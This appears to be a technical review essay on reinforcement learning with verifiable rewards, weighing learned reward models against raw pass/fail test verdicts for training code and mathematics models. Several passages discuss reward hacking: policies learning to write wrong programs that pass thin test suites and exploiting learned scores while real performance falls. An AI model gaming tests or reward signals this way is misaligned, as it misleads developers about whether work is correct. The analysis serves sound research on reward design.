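# Learned reward models as smoothers of pass/fail verifier signals

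## Pass/fail verdicts, learned scores and what smoothing means

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where a program can check the result. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a solution to a coding or mathematics problem. An automatic check, called the verifier, accepts or rejects the solution, and the training algorithm makes accepted solutions more likely. In mathematics the verifier is usually an answer checker, which compares the final answer with a reference. In code it is a suite of unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. In formal mathematics it is a proof checker. In each case the verifier returns a one-bit verdict, 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

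A pass/fail verdict provides only one bit to learn from, even when the solution runs to a hundred lines, and that bit is sometimes wrong. Some developers therefore fit a reward model to many solutions and their verdicts, then train the policy on the learned score, a graded number that the reward model gives each new solution. The Chinese company DeepSeek has used both approaches. It used a learned score for code in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) and raw verdicts in DeepSeek-R1, the model that popularised RLVR according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors. Other developers combine the two signals.

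Smoothing means replacing or supplementing the pass/fail verdict with a learned score. The term covers three different operations, and a result that supports one may not apply to the other two. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

### How a policy learns from verdicts

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy samples a group of outputs, often eight or sixteen (DeepSeek used 64), and the verifier checks every one. The algorithm then works out each output's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

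Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / s

where rᵢ is the reward of output i, μ the average reward in the group and s the standard deviation. Finally the optimizer changes the policy's parameters. Every token of an output with a positive advantage becomes more probable and every token of an output with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Then the loop starts again with the updated policy. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO reads that expectation off the group, which saves the memory.

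With pass/fail rewards, if k of the G outputs pass, then s = √(k(G − k))/G, a passing output has the advantage √((G − k)/k), and a failing output has −√(k/(G − k)). Training therefore reinforces each passing output more strongly when fewer outputs pass.

If all the outputs pass or all of them fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. (Implementations add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Each output has a direction in parameter space that would make it more probable. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the GRPO update for a prompt is exactly the average direction of the passing outputs minus the average direction of the failing ones, multiplied by s. The value of s is largest when half the group passes and falls to zero when all pass or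 all fail.

Such uniform groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G outputs is uniform with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With groups of eight, this is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05, where groups of 64 would lower it to about 4%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform. The DAPO algorithm discards these groups and samples more prompts to replace them, which fills the training batch with useful groups, but the policy learns nothing from the discarded problems.

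Researchers disagree about whether to divide by s. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the division favours prompts on which nearly all outputs pass or nearly all fail, because s is small there and the advantages are large. A variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division for that reason. Lambert worries about dropping it because a hard problem with a single success may be the most valuable prompt in the batch. For groups of eight, the difference is moderate. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, a group with one pass gets 66% as much weight as an evenly split group if advantages are divided by s, and 44% if they aren't.

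### Wrong verdicts, and eight programs

A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong output and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. For example, an answer checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" if the reference answer is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the share of wrong outputs that pass and the false-negative rate as the share of correct outputs that fail. Both rates depend on what the designer counts as correct. If a solution is supposed to contain valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive, and an answer checker will produce many of these.

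Suppose a policy writes eight programs for one problem. Programs A and B are correct and pass the test suite. Program C is wrong but also passes, because the suite has too few tests to catch its error. Programs D to H are wrong and fail. The verifier therefore passes three programs when it should pass two.

| Programs | In truth | Verdict | Advantage under the verdict | Advantage under the truth |
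|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | correct | 1 | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| C | wrong | 1 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| D to H | wrong | 0 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

Program C should lose probability, but it gains as much as each correct program does and receives a third of the group's total upward push. The correct programs get about a quarter less reinforcement than they would if C had been marked as a failure, and the five programs that rightly failed are pushed down somewhat more. The update is still useful, because the other two thirds of the upward push goes to the correct programs.

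The verifier's false-positive rate in this group is one in six, yet one in three of the passing programs is wrong. The gap widens on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem 2% of the time and the tests pass 2% of wrong programs, about half of the passing programs are wrong. The worst case is a group with no correct program, in which C alone passes. Correct labels would give every program the same reward and so provide no training signal, but the verdict gives C an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Lambert wants to keep this feature of GRPO because it boosts rare successes, but it boosts rare false positives just as much.

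How C's pass affects training depends on why C passed. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which are unrelated to the output's content, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of it. If C passed because it handles a few common inputs and ignores the rest, the error is systematic, and the policy can exploit it by learning to write more programs like C. The two error rates, which researchers often combine into a single figure (Youden's J), do not distinguish random errors from systematic ones.

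### Fitting a reward model to verdicts

GRPO doesn't require the reward to be a verdict. The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* came from a reward model that DeepSeek had trained on rule-based judgments of whether answers were right. Such a model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into one number, z. Developers fit it to verdicts in one of two ways.

The first is cross-entropy, which treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question. The model converts z into a probability of passing, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and training minimises

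L = −[ r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p) ]

where r is the verdict. The second is the Bradley-Terry loss, which came from work on human preferences. Training takes a passing and a failing output for the same prompt, with raw scores z₊ and z₋, and minimises

L = −log( 1 / (1 + e^−(z₊ − z₋)) )

The expression inside the logarithm is the model's estimate of the probability that the passing output beats the failing one. The loss shrinks as the passing output's score rises relative to the failing one's.

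Cross-entropy treats the eight programs as eight labelled examples. It doesn't compare outputs, so it can also use groups in which every output has the same verdict. Bradley-Terry turns the programs into fifteen pairs, each of A, B and C against each of D to H. Five of those pairs train the model to prefer C to another wrong program. The two pairs that would be most useful, A over C and B over C, never appear because all three programs have the same verdict. Neither loss contains direct information about which of two passing programs is better, so any ordering the model produces among them must come from what it learned on other problems.

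Bradley-Terry also determines only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss, so the same score on two problems need not mean the same thing. This does no harm in GRPO training, because GRPO subtracts the group average. It would matter to a developer who wanted to set one threshold across problems or add the score to a verdict.

An outcome reward model scores whole solutions. (Lambert keeps the term for models trained by cross-entropy, while others use it for any model that predicts whether a solution is right.) The idea goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which compared a model that made one prediction per solution with one that made a prediction after every token. The per-token model learned more slowly at first but ended up better, while the other soon overfitted. Both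 learned only from the final result, so in the per-token version every token of a failed solution carries the label 0, even those in good early steps.

A process reward model scores each reasoning step and needs a label for each one. Its loss is the same cross-entropy, summed over the steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines an outcome reward as zero at every token except the last, and a step reward as zero except at the end of each step.

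### Three meanings of smoothing

Running the same program against the same tests gives the same verdict each time, barring a timeout or some other execution problem, so repeated runs don't average out any noise. Chance enters through the choice of tests. Program C passed the few tests written for this problem. Suppose it gives wrong results on a fifth of the inputs that a test-writer might pick. It would then pass a suite of three independent tests about half the time, and a suite of thirty about once in eight hundred.

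The most direct way to reduce the error in a thin test suite is to write more tests. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that adding tests steadily improved the choice of the best program from a set of candidates, with larger gains on harder problems. With one test per problem, Gemma-2-27B-it did much worse than Llama 3.1 70B as the source of the signal, but with a hundred tests the two were about level. These results are for selecting among finished programs, not for training, but they fit the view that much of the error in a thin suite comes from chance in which tests it happens to include.

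A learned score can do something similar without new tests, by using data from other problems. Suppose the reward model cannot distinguish C from a set of training programs with the same sort of bug, and 40% of those programs passed their own suites. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives all of them p = 0.4, which effectively averages over many test suites even though each problem had only one. Now suppose the model scores A and B at 0.95, C at 0.4 and the five failures at 0.05. The GRPO formula then gives C an advantage of +0.21, down from +1.29 under the pass/fail verdict. This is a large improvement, but C still scores above the group's average, and its score would have to fall below 0.31 before the policy learned to avoid it.

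The repair depends on the suites having different gaps. If nearly every suite omits a test for empty lists, programs that crash on empty lists pass almost all of them, and a well-fitted model gives those programs a score close to 1. Averaging removes only the errors that vary from suite to suite. The shared errors that remain are also the most likely to be exploitable, because the same trick works on many problems.

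The second meaning of smoothing is grading outputs that share a verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. In *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023) give the example of two Fibonacci functions that differ only in that one stops when n equals 0 and the other when n is 0 or less. Both pass all three tests, but the first breaks on negative inputs. Gorinski and colleagues hoped that a learned critic might come to detect such differences, though they called the idea hypothetical. They also conceded that the better function may be one that raises a specific error, since the standard sequence has no negative terms. Ranking passing programs therefore requires a standard beyond the tests' verdicts.

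Learned scores are attractive when every program in a group gets the same verdict. If all eight fail, the verdict gives the policy nothing to learn from, but a score that ranks a near miss above a program that does not compile still shows it which attempts were better. *CodeScaler* (2026), which presents a reward model for code, attributes its gains over binary test rewards to this denser signal.

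Finer grading is risky, however, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Take eight correct programs, four of which the reward model scores at 0.96 and four at 0.94. The average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A difference of 0.02, which may reflect only variable names, moves the policy about as much as the difference between right and wrong does. With pass/fail rewards, all eight advantages would be zero and these programs would not move the policy. Whether finer grading helps therefore depends on how well the model ranks programs within each class, which overall accuracy at telling passes from failures does not measure.

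The third meaning of smoothing is spreading credit over steps. The verdict arrives once, at the end, and GRPO gives the same advantage to every token. If program D is sound except for its last line, the good lines lose probability along with the bad one. The same good lines may also occur in A and B, where they gain probability, so over many samples the pushes on shared lines roughly cancel, but generating that many samples takes a lot of compute. With a process reward model, *DeepSeekMath* instead normalises the step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards, so a late mistake is no longer treated the same as an early one.

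Step labels can come from people or from the verifier. To get them from the verifier, the developer cuts a solution off after some step, has a model finish it several times, and checks the results. Pan and colleagues describe a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds, and a soft label, which is the share that succeed. Three passes out of eight give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375. Unlike the average in the test-suite case, the soft label averages over the ways a solution might continue, with the tests held fixed. If the suite wrongly accepts programs like C, it also accepts them as continuations, so the step labels contain the same error.

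### Early systems for code

The first attempts to enrich test results for training code models predate the term RLVR. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Salesforce Research gave the policy a reward of −1 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed a test and +1 for one that passed them all. They compared each reward with that of a baseline program for the same problem. They also trained a smaller model, the critic, by cross-entropy to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and used its token-by-token predictions to weight the update. The test results still determined whether training made a program more or less likely, and the critic only distributed the credit among its tokens. On APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems, a model with 770 million parameters solved 1.62% of problems at the first attempt with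 equal credit for every token, 1.64% with a simple rule that steadily reduced the credit along the program, and 2.20% with the critic. These scores are very low by current standards.

A year later, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) presented PPOCoder in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They kept the same four reward levels but judged them too sparse to guide the policy alone, so they added two hand-designed scores, for how much of a reference solution's syntax tree and data flow the program reproduced, and a penalty for drifting from the original model. The added scores make the reward finer without a learned score, but a correct program that is structured differently from the reference earns less than one that copies it. Gorinski and colleagues at Huawei, also in 2023, rewarded the share of tests passed and trained their critic to predict the reward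 of a whole program. They also tried step-by-step estimates, but these often made training worse, which they attributed to using a critic trained on complete programs to evaluate fragments.

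## The case for training on a learned score

DeepSeek argued for a learned score in a short passage of *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (June 2024) on the reinforcement-learning stage of its coding model. The training data had about 40,000 code and mathematics prompts, and every code prompt came with test cases. Some code prompts had too few tests to catch every error, so DeepSeek thought the raw pass/fail signal might be "noisy and sub-optimal". It trained a reward model on the test results and used the model's score as the reward in GRPO. DeepSeek argued that this score was more robust than the raw signal and generalised better.

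The evidence was a single comparison, in which DeepSeek trained a policy on each signal and plotted the share of problems each policy solved on the first attempt. It used two in-house test sets, one drawn from the programming site LeetCode and the other a Chinese counterpart. DeepSeek wrote that the learned score "clearly outperforms" the raw signal, and used it in all later experiments for that model. The plots cover about 600 training steps, and solve rates range from roughly 12% to 22% on the first set and 10% to 16% on the second, so the lead is a few percentage points.

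It is hard to tell how reliable that lead is. The plots have no error bars, and *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* does not report the size of the reward model, the number of tests behind a typical prompt, the number of problems in the in-house sets or the length of the full training run. It also does not include a third run using the raw verdict with more tests per problem, which would have shown whether having too few tests was the problem.

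DeepSeek itself abandoned this approach within six months. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company rewarded solutions to LeetCode problems with feedback from test cases, because rules are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and kept a reward model for questions that rules cannot check. It also used raw verdicts to train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). By the time of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company had dropped scalar reward models. It used rules and test cases where they sufficed and had the policy grade other work against rubrics. In 2024 DeepSeek cited cheating, not noise, as its reason, so the change doesn't settle whether the argument from noise was sound. Other developers have continued to build reward models for code, such as CodeScaler.

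### The learned score as an average over test suites

Treating the test suite as a random draw makes the argument exact. For a problem x and a program y, define

q(x, y) = the probability that y passes a suite drawn for x.

In the earlier example, 40% of the programs that resembled C had passed, and the best-fitting score was 0.4. The general case follows from the loss. If a fraction q of such a set passed and the model gives every program in it the score p, the average cross-entropy is

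L(p) = −[ q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p) ]

The derivative is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is zero only at p = q, so the best-fitting score is the pass rate of such programs across many suites.

If each of five independent tests catches a wrong program with probability 0.3, the program passes all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A correct program always passes, so the pass/fail verdict ties the two on about 17% of problems. An ideal learned score gives each program its probability of passing, 0.17 for the wrong one and 1 for the correct one, so it ranks them correctly on every problem.

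DeepSeek called its training data "preference data", which suggests that it trained on pairs of outputs with the Bradley-Terry loss. A model trained that way also learns to rank a correct program above this wrong one, because the two form a training pair only when the wrong one fails.

The ideal score helps most on problems that the policy can't solve yet. Suppose all eight programs in a group are wrong, each with an unrelated bug that the suite misses 17% of the time. In 77% of such groups at least one program passes by luck, and GRPO reinforces it as a success. The ideal score gives all eight programs 0.17, so the policy learns nothing from the group, just as with correct labels. (If the bugs differ in how easily tests catch them, the ideal score is less well behaved. It estimates the chance of passing, so it prefers the bug that hides best.)

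The ideal score removes variance but not bias. A program's ideal score is q, which is also its average verdict over all the suites that someone might have written. If the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, without division by the standard deviation, the two signals push the policy in the same direction on average, though the verdict does so more erratically. Training on enough different problems will average out much of this variation. This fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion from 58 studies that random errors mostly slow learning, though they also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

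The policy's own averaging works less well when training repeatedly returns to the same problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so further samples on that problem only repeat the error. A reward model that has learned from other problems can in principle correct it.

### An older test of the idea

Researchers were smoothing noisy rewards before language models were trained on pass/fail verdicts. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained agents on rewards they had deliberately corrupted, and replaced each sampled reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward. In the simplest case, the estimate is the mean of N rewards received in the same situation, and its variance is that of a single reward divided by N.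 Their proof that this reduces the variance of the whole update also requires that the reward not vary inversely with the value of the next state. A policy that writes one program and stops has no next state, so this condition always holds here.

They then tried neural-network estimators on four simulated robot-control tasks. With a little Gaussian noise on the reward, the estimators beat the better of two baselines by 29% on average, and by 176% with the most noise tested. With no noise, the estimators did worse on all four tasks, by 7.6% on average. A learned reward has errors of its own, so using one helps only if there is enough noise to remove.

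The two settings also differ in where the N samples come from. Romoff and colleagues redrew the noise at every step, so an agent that revisited a situation got a fresh sample. With a fixed test suite, fresh samples have to come from other problems. In the five-test example, a single verdict on the wrong program has a standard deviation of 0.37. A hundred similar programs, each written for a different problem, would reduce the error of the estimated pass rate to about 0.04. If the hundred programs came from only ten problems, and the programs for each problem passed or failed together, there would be only ten independent draws. The error would then be about 0.12, and sampling more programs per problem would not reduce it.

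*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined outputs of Qwen2.5 models and found that one verifier's errors within a training group tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 across groups of eight for answer checking, though part of this may only reflect that some prompts are harder than others. According to the paper, adding verifiers and taking a majority vote does not help, because the dependence is between the outputs in a group, not between verifiers. For a developer fitting a reward model, the variety of problems therefore matters more than the number of verdicts.

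### Luck and blind spots

The derivation assumed that suites have different gaps. The table gives the probability that a wrong program passes, for three kinds of bug and four sizes of suite.

| Chance that one test catches the bug | 3 tests | 5 tests | 20 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34% | 17% | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

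In the first two rows, the program passes by luck, and either more tests or a well-fitted score will expose it. In the last row, the program has a bug that no suite tests for, such as mishandling an empty list, so q = 1 and the ideal learned score is also 1.

Many real gaps probably lie between these cases. Suppose that a fraction b of suites come from writers who never test for the bug, while in the rest each of k tests catches it with probability c. Then

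q = b + (1 − b)(1 − c)ᵏ

With b = 0.6, c = 0.3 and k = 5, the wrong program's ideal score is 0.67. It still ranks below a correct program, but the gap has shrunk from 0.83 to 0.33, and a reward model with modest errors could easily erase that gap. More tests from the same writers can remove only the second term, so q never falls below 0.6. The danger is greatest when one person, script or language model wrote all the suites, because b is then likely to be close to 0 or 1 for any given bug.

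This split between luck and blind spots differs from the usual one between random and systematic errors. Even a lucky pass counts as systematic under the definition in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), because it depends on the problem and the program. The averaging argument works even for errors that are systematic in this sense, as long as the gaps vary from problem to problem independently of the kind of bug.

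In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues tested a case where the gap does not vary. They trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy produced, so almost every output earned the full reward, and progress stalled below the level reached with a clean verifier. A reward model would not have fixed this, because every near miss in its training data would be labeled 1 and a perfect fit would reproduce the error. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar error in a deployed mathematics checker, which accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger.

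Zhang tested how much luck matters in practice on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with an average of 3.1 tests each. One group of runs used those tests as the reward, and the other used MBPP+, an automatically generated extension with 105.4 tests per problem. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training problems and the 400 steps of GRPO. The smaller test sets inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, yet the two groups finished only 0.20 points apart on held-out problems. The policy had just 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were easy, so the result may not carry over to larger models or longer training. But it suggests that luck in the tests can be common and still do little harm. If so, either DeepSeek's tests were much more misleading than MBPP's, or part of DeepSeek's gain came from something other than averaging, such as finer distinctions between programs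 with the same pass/fail result.

### What pretraining adds, and what it costs

Defenders of the learned score argue that a reward model may catch bugs that test suites miss. It starts as a language model trained on a great deal of code, so it may detect that a function will crash on an empty list even if no suite in its training data tests for one. Training on the bugs that suites do catch also teaches it that faulty programs tend to fail, and it may extend that rule to faults that no suite catches.

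The reply is plausible, but it depends on how much data the model has about the bug in question. If programs with this bug are rare, the model can still score them low based on the general rule that faulty code fails. If they are common and always pass, cross-entropy penalises the model for every low score it gives them, and with enough training the labels override what it learned in pretraining. Training on more verdicts therefore averages out chance errors, but it also reinforces high scores for bugs that the verifier consistently misses.

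The model must also be able to spot the bug by reading the code. Zhang asked large models to judge, without running them, a mixture of correct programs and wrong ones that had passed the MBPP tests. The results are given as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a judge scores a random correct program above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On programs by two policies of about a billion parameters, GPT-5.6 reached 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89. A baseline that used only code length scored 0.63 to 0.67. Nobody had fitted these judges to MBPP's verdicts for this task, so the knowledge that the reply depends on does exist, at least when the judge is far stronger than the policy.

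It was much less useful against stronger policies. When judging its own wrong programs that had passed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached only 0.62, and another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, reached 0.64. The errors themselves were harder to spot. Self-favouritism doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because they stayed between 0.59 and 0.64 when the two models judged each other's programs. Even these scores may overstate the judges' ability. For roughly four in five of the accepted wrong programs, the sample contained no correct program for the same problem, so the judges may partly have been recognising problems whose tests were weak. That skill doesn't help in GRPO, which compares programs within one problem.

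The reply is therefore strongest when the reward model is large, the policy is weaker, and the bugs are visible in the code but rare in the training data. Frontier developers have the least to gain, because their policies are already among the strongest models available.

But a reward model also makes errors that a test suite would not. If its expected outputs are right, a suite accepts every correct program, whatever its style, while a reward model may give a lower score to an unfamiliar style. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its Youden's J is 0.59. As a rough comparison, the five-test suite in the worked example accepts 17% of wrong programs and rejects no correct ones, for a J of 0.83. The comparison crosses domains and reduces a graded score to a yes or no, so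 it proves nothing about code. It does show that a learned judge can lose more by rejecting correct answers than it gains by accepting fewer wrong ones.

The errors that a learned score introduces also tend to fall on hard problems, where lucky passes do the most damage to the raw verdict and a learned score was therefore expected to help most. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 0.6% of correct outputs on the easiest quarter of problems but 49% on the hardest. Averaging several learned judges offers limited help because their errors overlap so heavily that nine frontier models amounted to about two independent votes.

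More tests, where a developer can get them, may work better than a learned score. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* compared a general reward model with large numbers of generated tests for choosing among candidate programs. On HumanEval Plus, a benchmark of Python problems, the reward model raised Llama3-8B's solve rate from 53.6% to 62.2%, and the generated tests raised it to 72.0%. On MBPP Plus, the reward model lowered the solve rate for three of the four policies, taking GPT-3.5 from 70.5% to 66.7%, while the tests raised GPT-3.5 to 76.0%. The experiment covered only selection among finished programs, and its reward model was general, not fitted to verdicts on similar problems as DeepSeek's was. The model could therefore benefit from pretraining but not from averaging over test suites, and pretraining alone was less effective than running the code.

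## The case for training on the raw verdict

In January 2025, seven months after recommending a learned score for code, DeepSeek argued for doing without one. *DeepSeek-R1*, later published in *Nature* (Nature Asia, 2025), begins with R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. In mathematics, the model had to write its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a checker could find it. In competition programming, DeepSeek ran each program against hidden test cases. The format reward only required the model to put its reasoning between set tags. DeepSeek's training data also included 8,000 bugs from GitHub projects, where a fix had to pass all the unit tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

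DeepSeek used no neural reward model on these tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based". It had found such models susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline. (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects develop, quotes a milder version of the claim about hacking, that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking".) However, the one case of hacking that DeepSeek documents involved a reward model for helpfulness, trained on pairs of answers to general questions with DeepSeek's own V3 model as the judge. When a policy was trained against this model, its reward rose while its performance on problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, fell. This shows that a policy can exploit a learned score, but not whether it would exploit a model fitted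 to test results in the same way.

R1-Zero is stronger evidence. It trained on raw verdicts for 10,400 steps, and its solve rate on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek's earlier comparison, which favoured the learned score, covered only about 600 steps. If policies get better at exploiting a reward model as training continues, as DeepSeek believes, a lead at step 600 may not last. But DeepSeek reported no equally long run on a learned score, so R1-Zero shows only that raw verdicts can sustain very long training.

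DeepSeek also addressed its earlier complaint about thin test suites by writing better tests. It collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming contest sites that don't publish their official tests. An older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek then discarded any test that known-correct submissions failed, and from the rest it chose tests that caught known-wrong submissions. This reduces the noise that a learned score is supposed to average out.

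### Tülu 3 and the value model

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published two months before R1. The recipe keeps the usual objective of training on human preferences but puts a checking function v where the reward model used to be:

maximise E[ v(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

Here v is 10 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, and the second term penalizes drift from the starting model, with strength β. The 29,946 training prompts covered school and competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints, but not code.

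The Tülu team also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verdicts. On school mathematics, with six settings of β, verdicts alone did better, and the team concluded that the scores seemed to add noise. However, the reward model was apparently a general one, trained on preferences between chat answers, which limits what the result shows about smoothing. So neither Tülu 3 nor R1 appears to have tested the kind of score that DeepSeek had used for code in 2024.

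Tülu 3 did keep one learned estimate, from PPO's value model, which predicts at every token how much reward to expect. Training worked best when the value model was initialised from a reward model. The value model's influence depends on a PPO setting called λ. At λ = 1, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that token (leaving aside the drift penalty), so a poor prediction makes the update noisier but doesn't change which outputs training favours on average. At lower settings, predictions at later tokens also enter the advantage, and the verdict's direct weight on a token n places before the end is λⁿ. Tülu 3 used λ = 0.95, which gives the verdict a direct weight of only 0.6% a hundred tokens from the end, so most of a long answer gets its credit through the value model.

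DeepSeek's experience suggests that using learned predictions as more than a baseline can hurt performance. In its comparison on competition mathematics, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but nearly matched it at λ = 1, where PPO's learned predictions served only as a baseline. This is one comparison on one fairly small model, but it fits the case for raw verdicts.

### Is the verdict the target?

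The general argument is that the verdict is what the developer wants, or close to it, and that a reward model fitted to verdicts can't add information about correctness. The model can also introduce errors that the policy may exploit, and it takes compute to train, run and retrain.

The verdict matches what the developer wants most closely in competition mathematics, where a correct final answer is nearly the whole goal and the benchmarks use the same check. Competitive programming is similar, because hidden tests decide whether a submission counts. The verdict matches less well in bug fixing, where the developer wants the fault gone and nothing else broken, and the project's tests cover only part of that.

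Gupta and Joshi describe an earlier survey that went further, claiming that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. But if the tests are weak, a policy can pass them with incorrect code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a more limited claim. It lists the absence of reward-model error as RLVR's main advantage and names one remaining failure, solutions that pass without being correct. This failure includes every false positive, so the value of the advantage depends on how good the tests are.

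### Can a fitted model add information?

Whether a learned score can add anything about correctness depends on whether the verdict is exact. Let T be whether an output is correct, V the verdict and S the learned score. The information that S adds to V can't exceed the uncertainty that V leaves:

I(T; S | V) ≤ H(T | V)

where I is mutual information and H is entropy, both in bits. If the verdict is exact, V determines T and the right-hand side is zero, so even a perfect score adds nothing about correctness. A 2024 experiment in mathematics agrees, in that an outcome reward model added nothing to exact verdicts.

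Incomplete tests leave some uncertainty about whether a program is correct. The table gives the share of the original uncertainty that remains after the verdict, H(T | V) / H(T), for a policy whose wrong programs all have bugs that each test catches with probability 0.3.

| Share of programs that are correct | 5 tests | 20 tests | Exact verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 2% | 65% | 3% | 0% |

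On hard problems with few tests, about two thirds of the uncertainty remains, so a learned score could help a lot. With twenty tests, it could add almost nothing. These figures are upper limits on the benefit, and a real reward model will achieve only part of it. They also assume that tests can catch the bugs.

A reward model can supply some of the missing information because it draws on pretraining and on verdicts on other problems. So the claim that a reward model adds nothing holds for exact answer checking but not, at least in principle, for code with few tests, the case DeepSeek had in mind in 2024.

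The inequality applies to a score used alongside the verdict. In 2024 DeepSeek used the score in place of the verdict, which discards the test result for each program the policy writes. If the verdict is exact, replacing it can only lose information about correctness. If the tests miss bugs, the score may correctly be low for some wrong programs that passed, but it may also be high for wrong programs that failed.

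The information argument also doesn't cover the other use of a learned score, ranking near misses in a group whose outputs all fail.

### New errors and costs

The claim that a learned score adds exploitable errors rests on how few of the possible outputs a reward model is trained on. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs of a thousand tokens. Pan and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on a finite sample must generalise to outputs outside it, and that reinforcement learning moves the policy steadily away from that sample. They add that even small changes in wording produce unfamiliar inputs, which helps explain why scores can change when the content doesn't. A test suite doesn't have this problem with unfamiliar code, because it runs the program. Experiments on overoptimization, in which a policy raises its learned score while its real performance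 falls, support this general concern.

A policy can also over-optimize raw verdicts. The Tülu team found that loosening the drift penalty usually lowered the policy's average score across all evaluations, even though the reward came from a program. The two signals therefore differ only in how easily a policy can over-optimize them, and that difference depends on how good the tests are.

DeepSeek objects to learned reward models, but not to every learned judge. In its experience, rules and language models that compare an answer with a known reference both held up well against hacking. It found the language-model comparison most effective for answers of a phrase or a sentence, and less so for long or open-ended work. Comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than deciding from the solution alone whether it is right, as a reward model must.

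Training on the raw verdict saves only a modest amount of compute unless the reward model is refitted often. For Tülu 3, training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 9 hours on eight GPUs, while the reinforcement learning of a policy of that size took 65 hours on eight GPUs. Refitting the reward model seven times during a run would roughly double the total compute. Verdicts can also be slow to produce. DeepSeek's rule-based checks needed no GPU memory, but they were slow enough that DeepSeek ran them in parallel with other work. It also held back from large-scale training on software engineering for R1 because the evaluations took too long. A reward model can score a patch without executing it, so for long software tasks the learned score may even be more efficient.

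### What developers use now

Gupta and Joshi write that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models, but the label covers several practices, so developers who use it may agree less than this suggests. Their definition of a verifier includes language models that judge a response against a reference, some of them trained for the job. A developer who compares strings and one who runs a neural network can therefore both say they use verifiable rewards.

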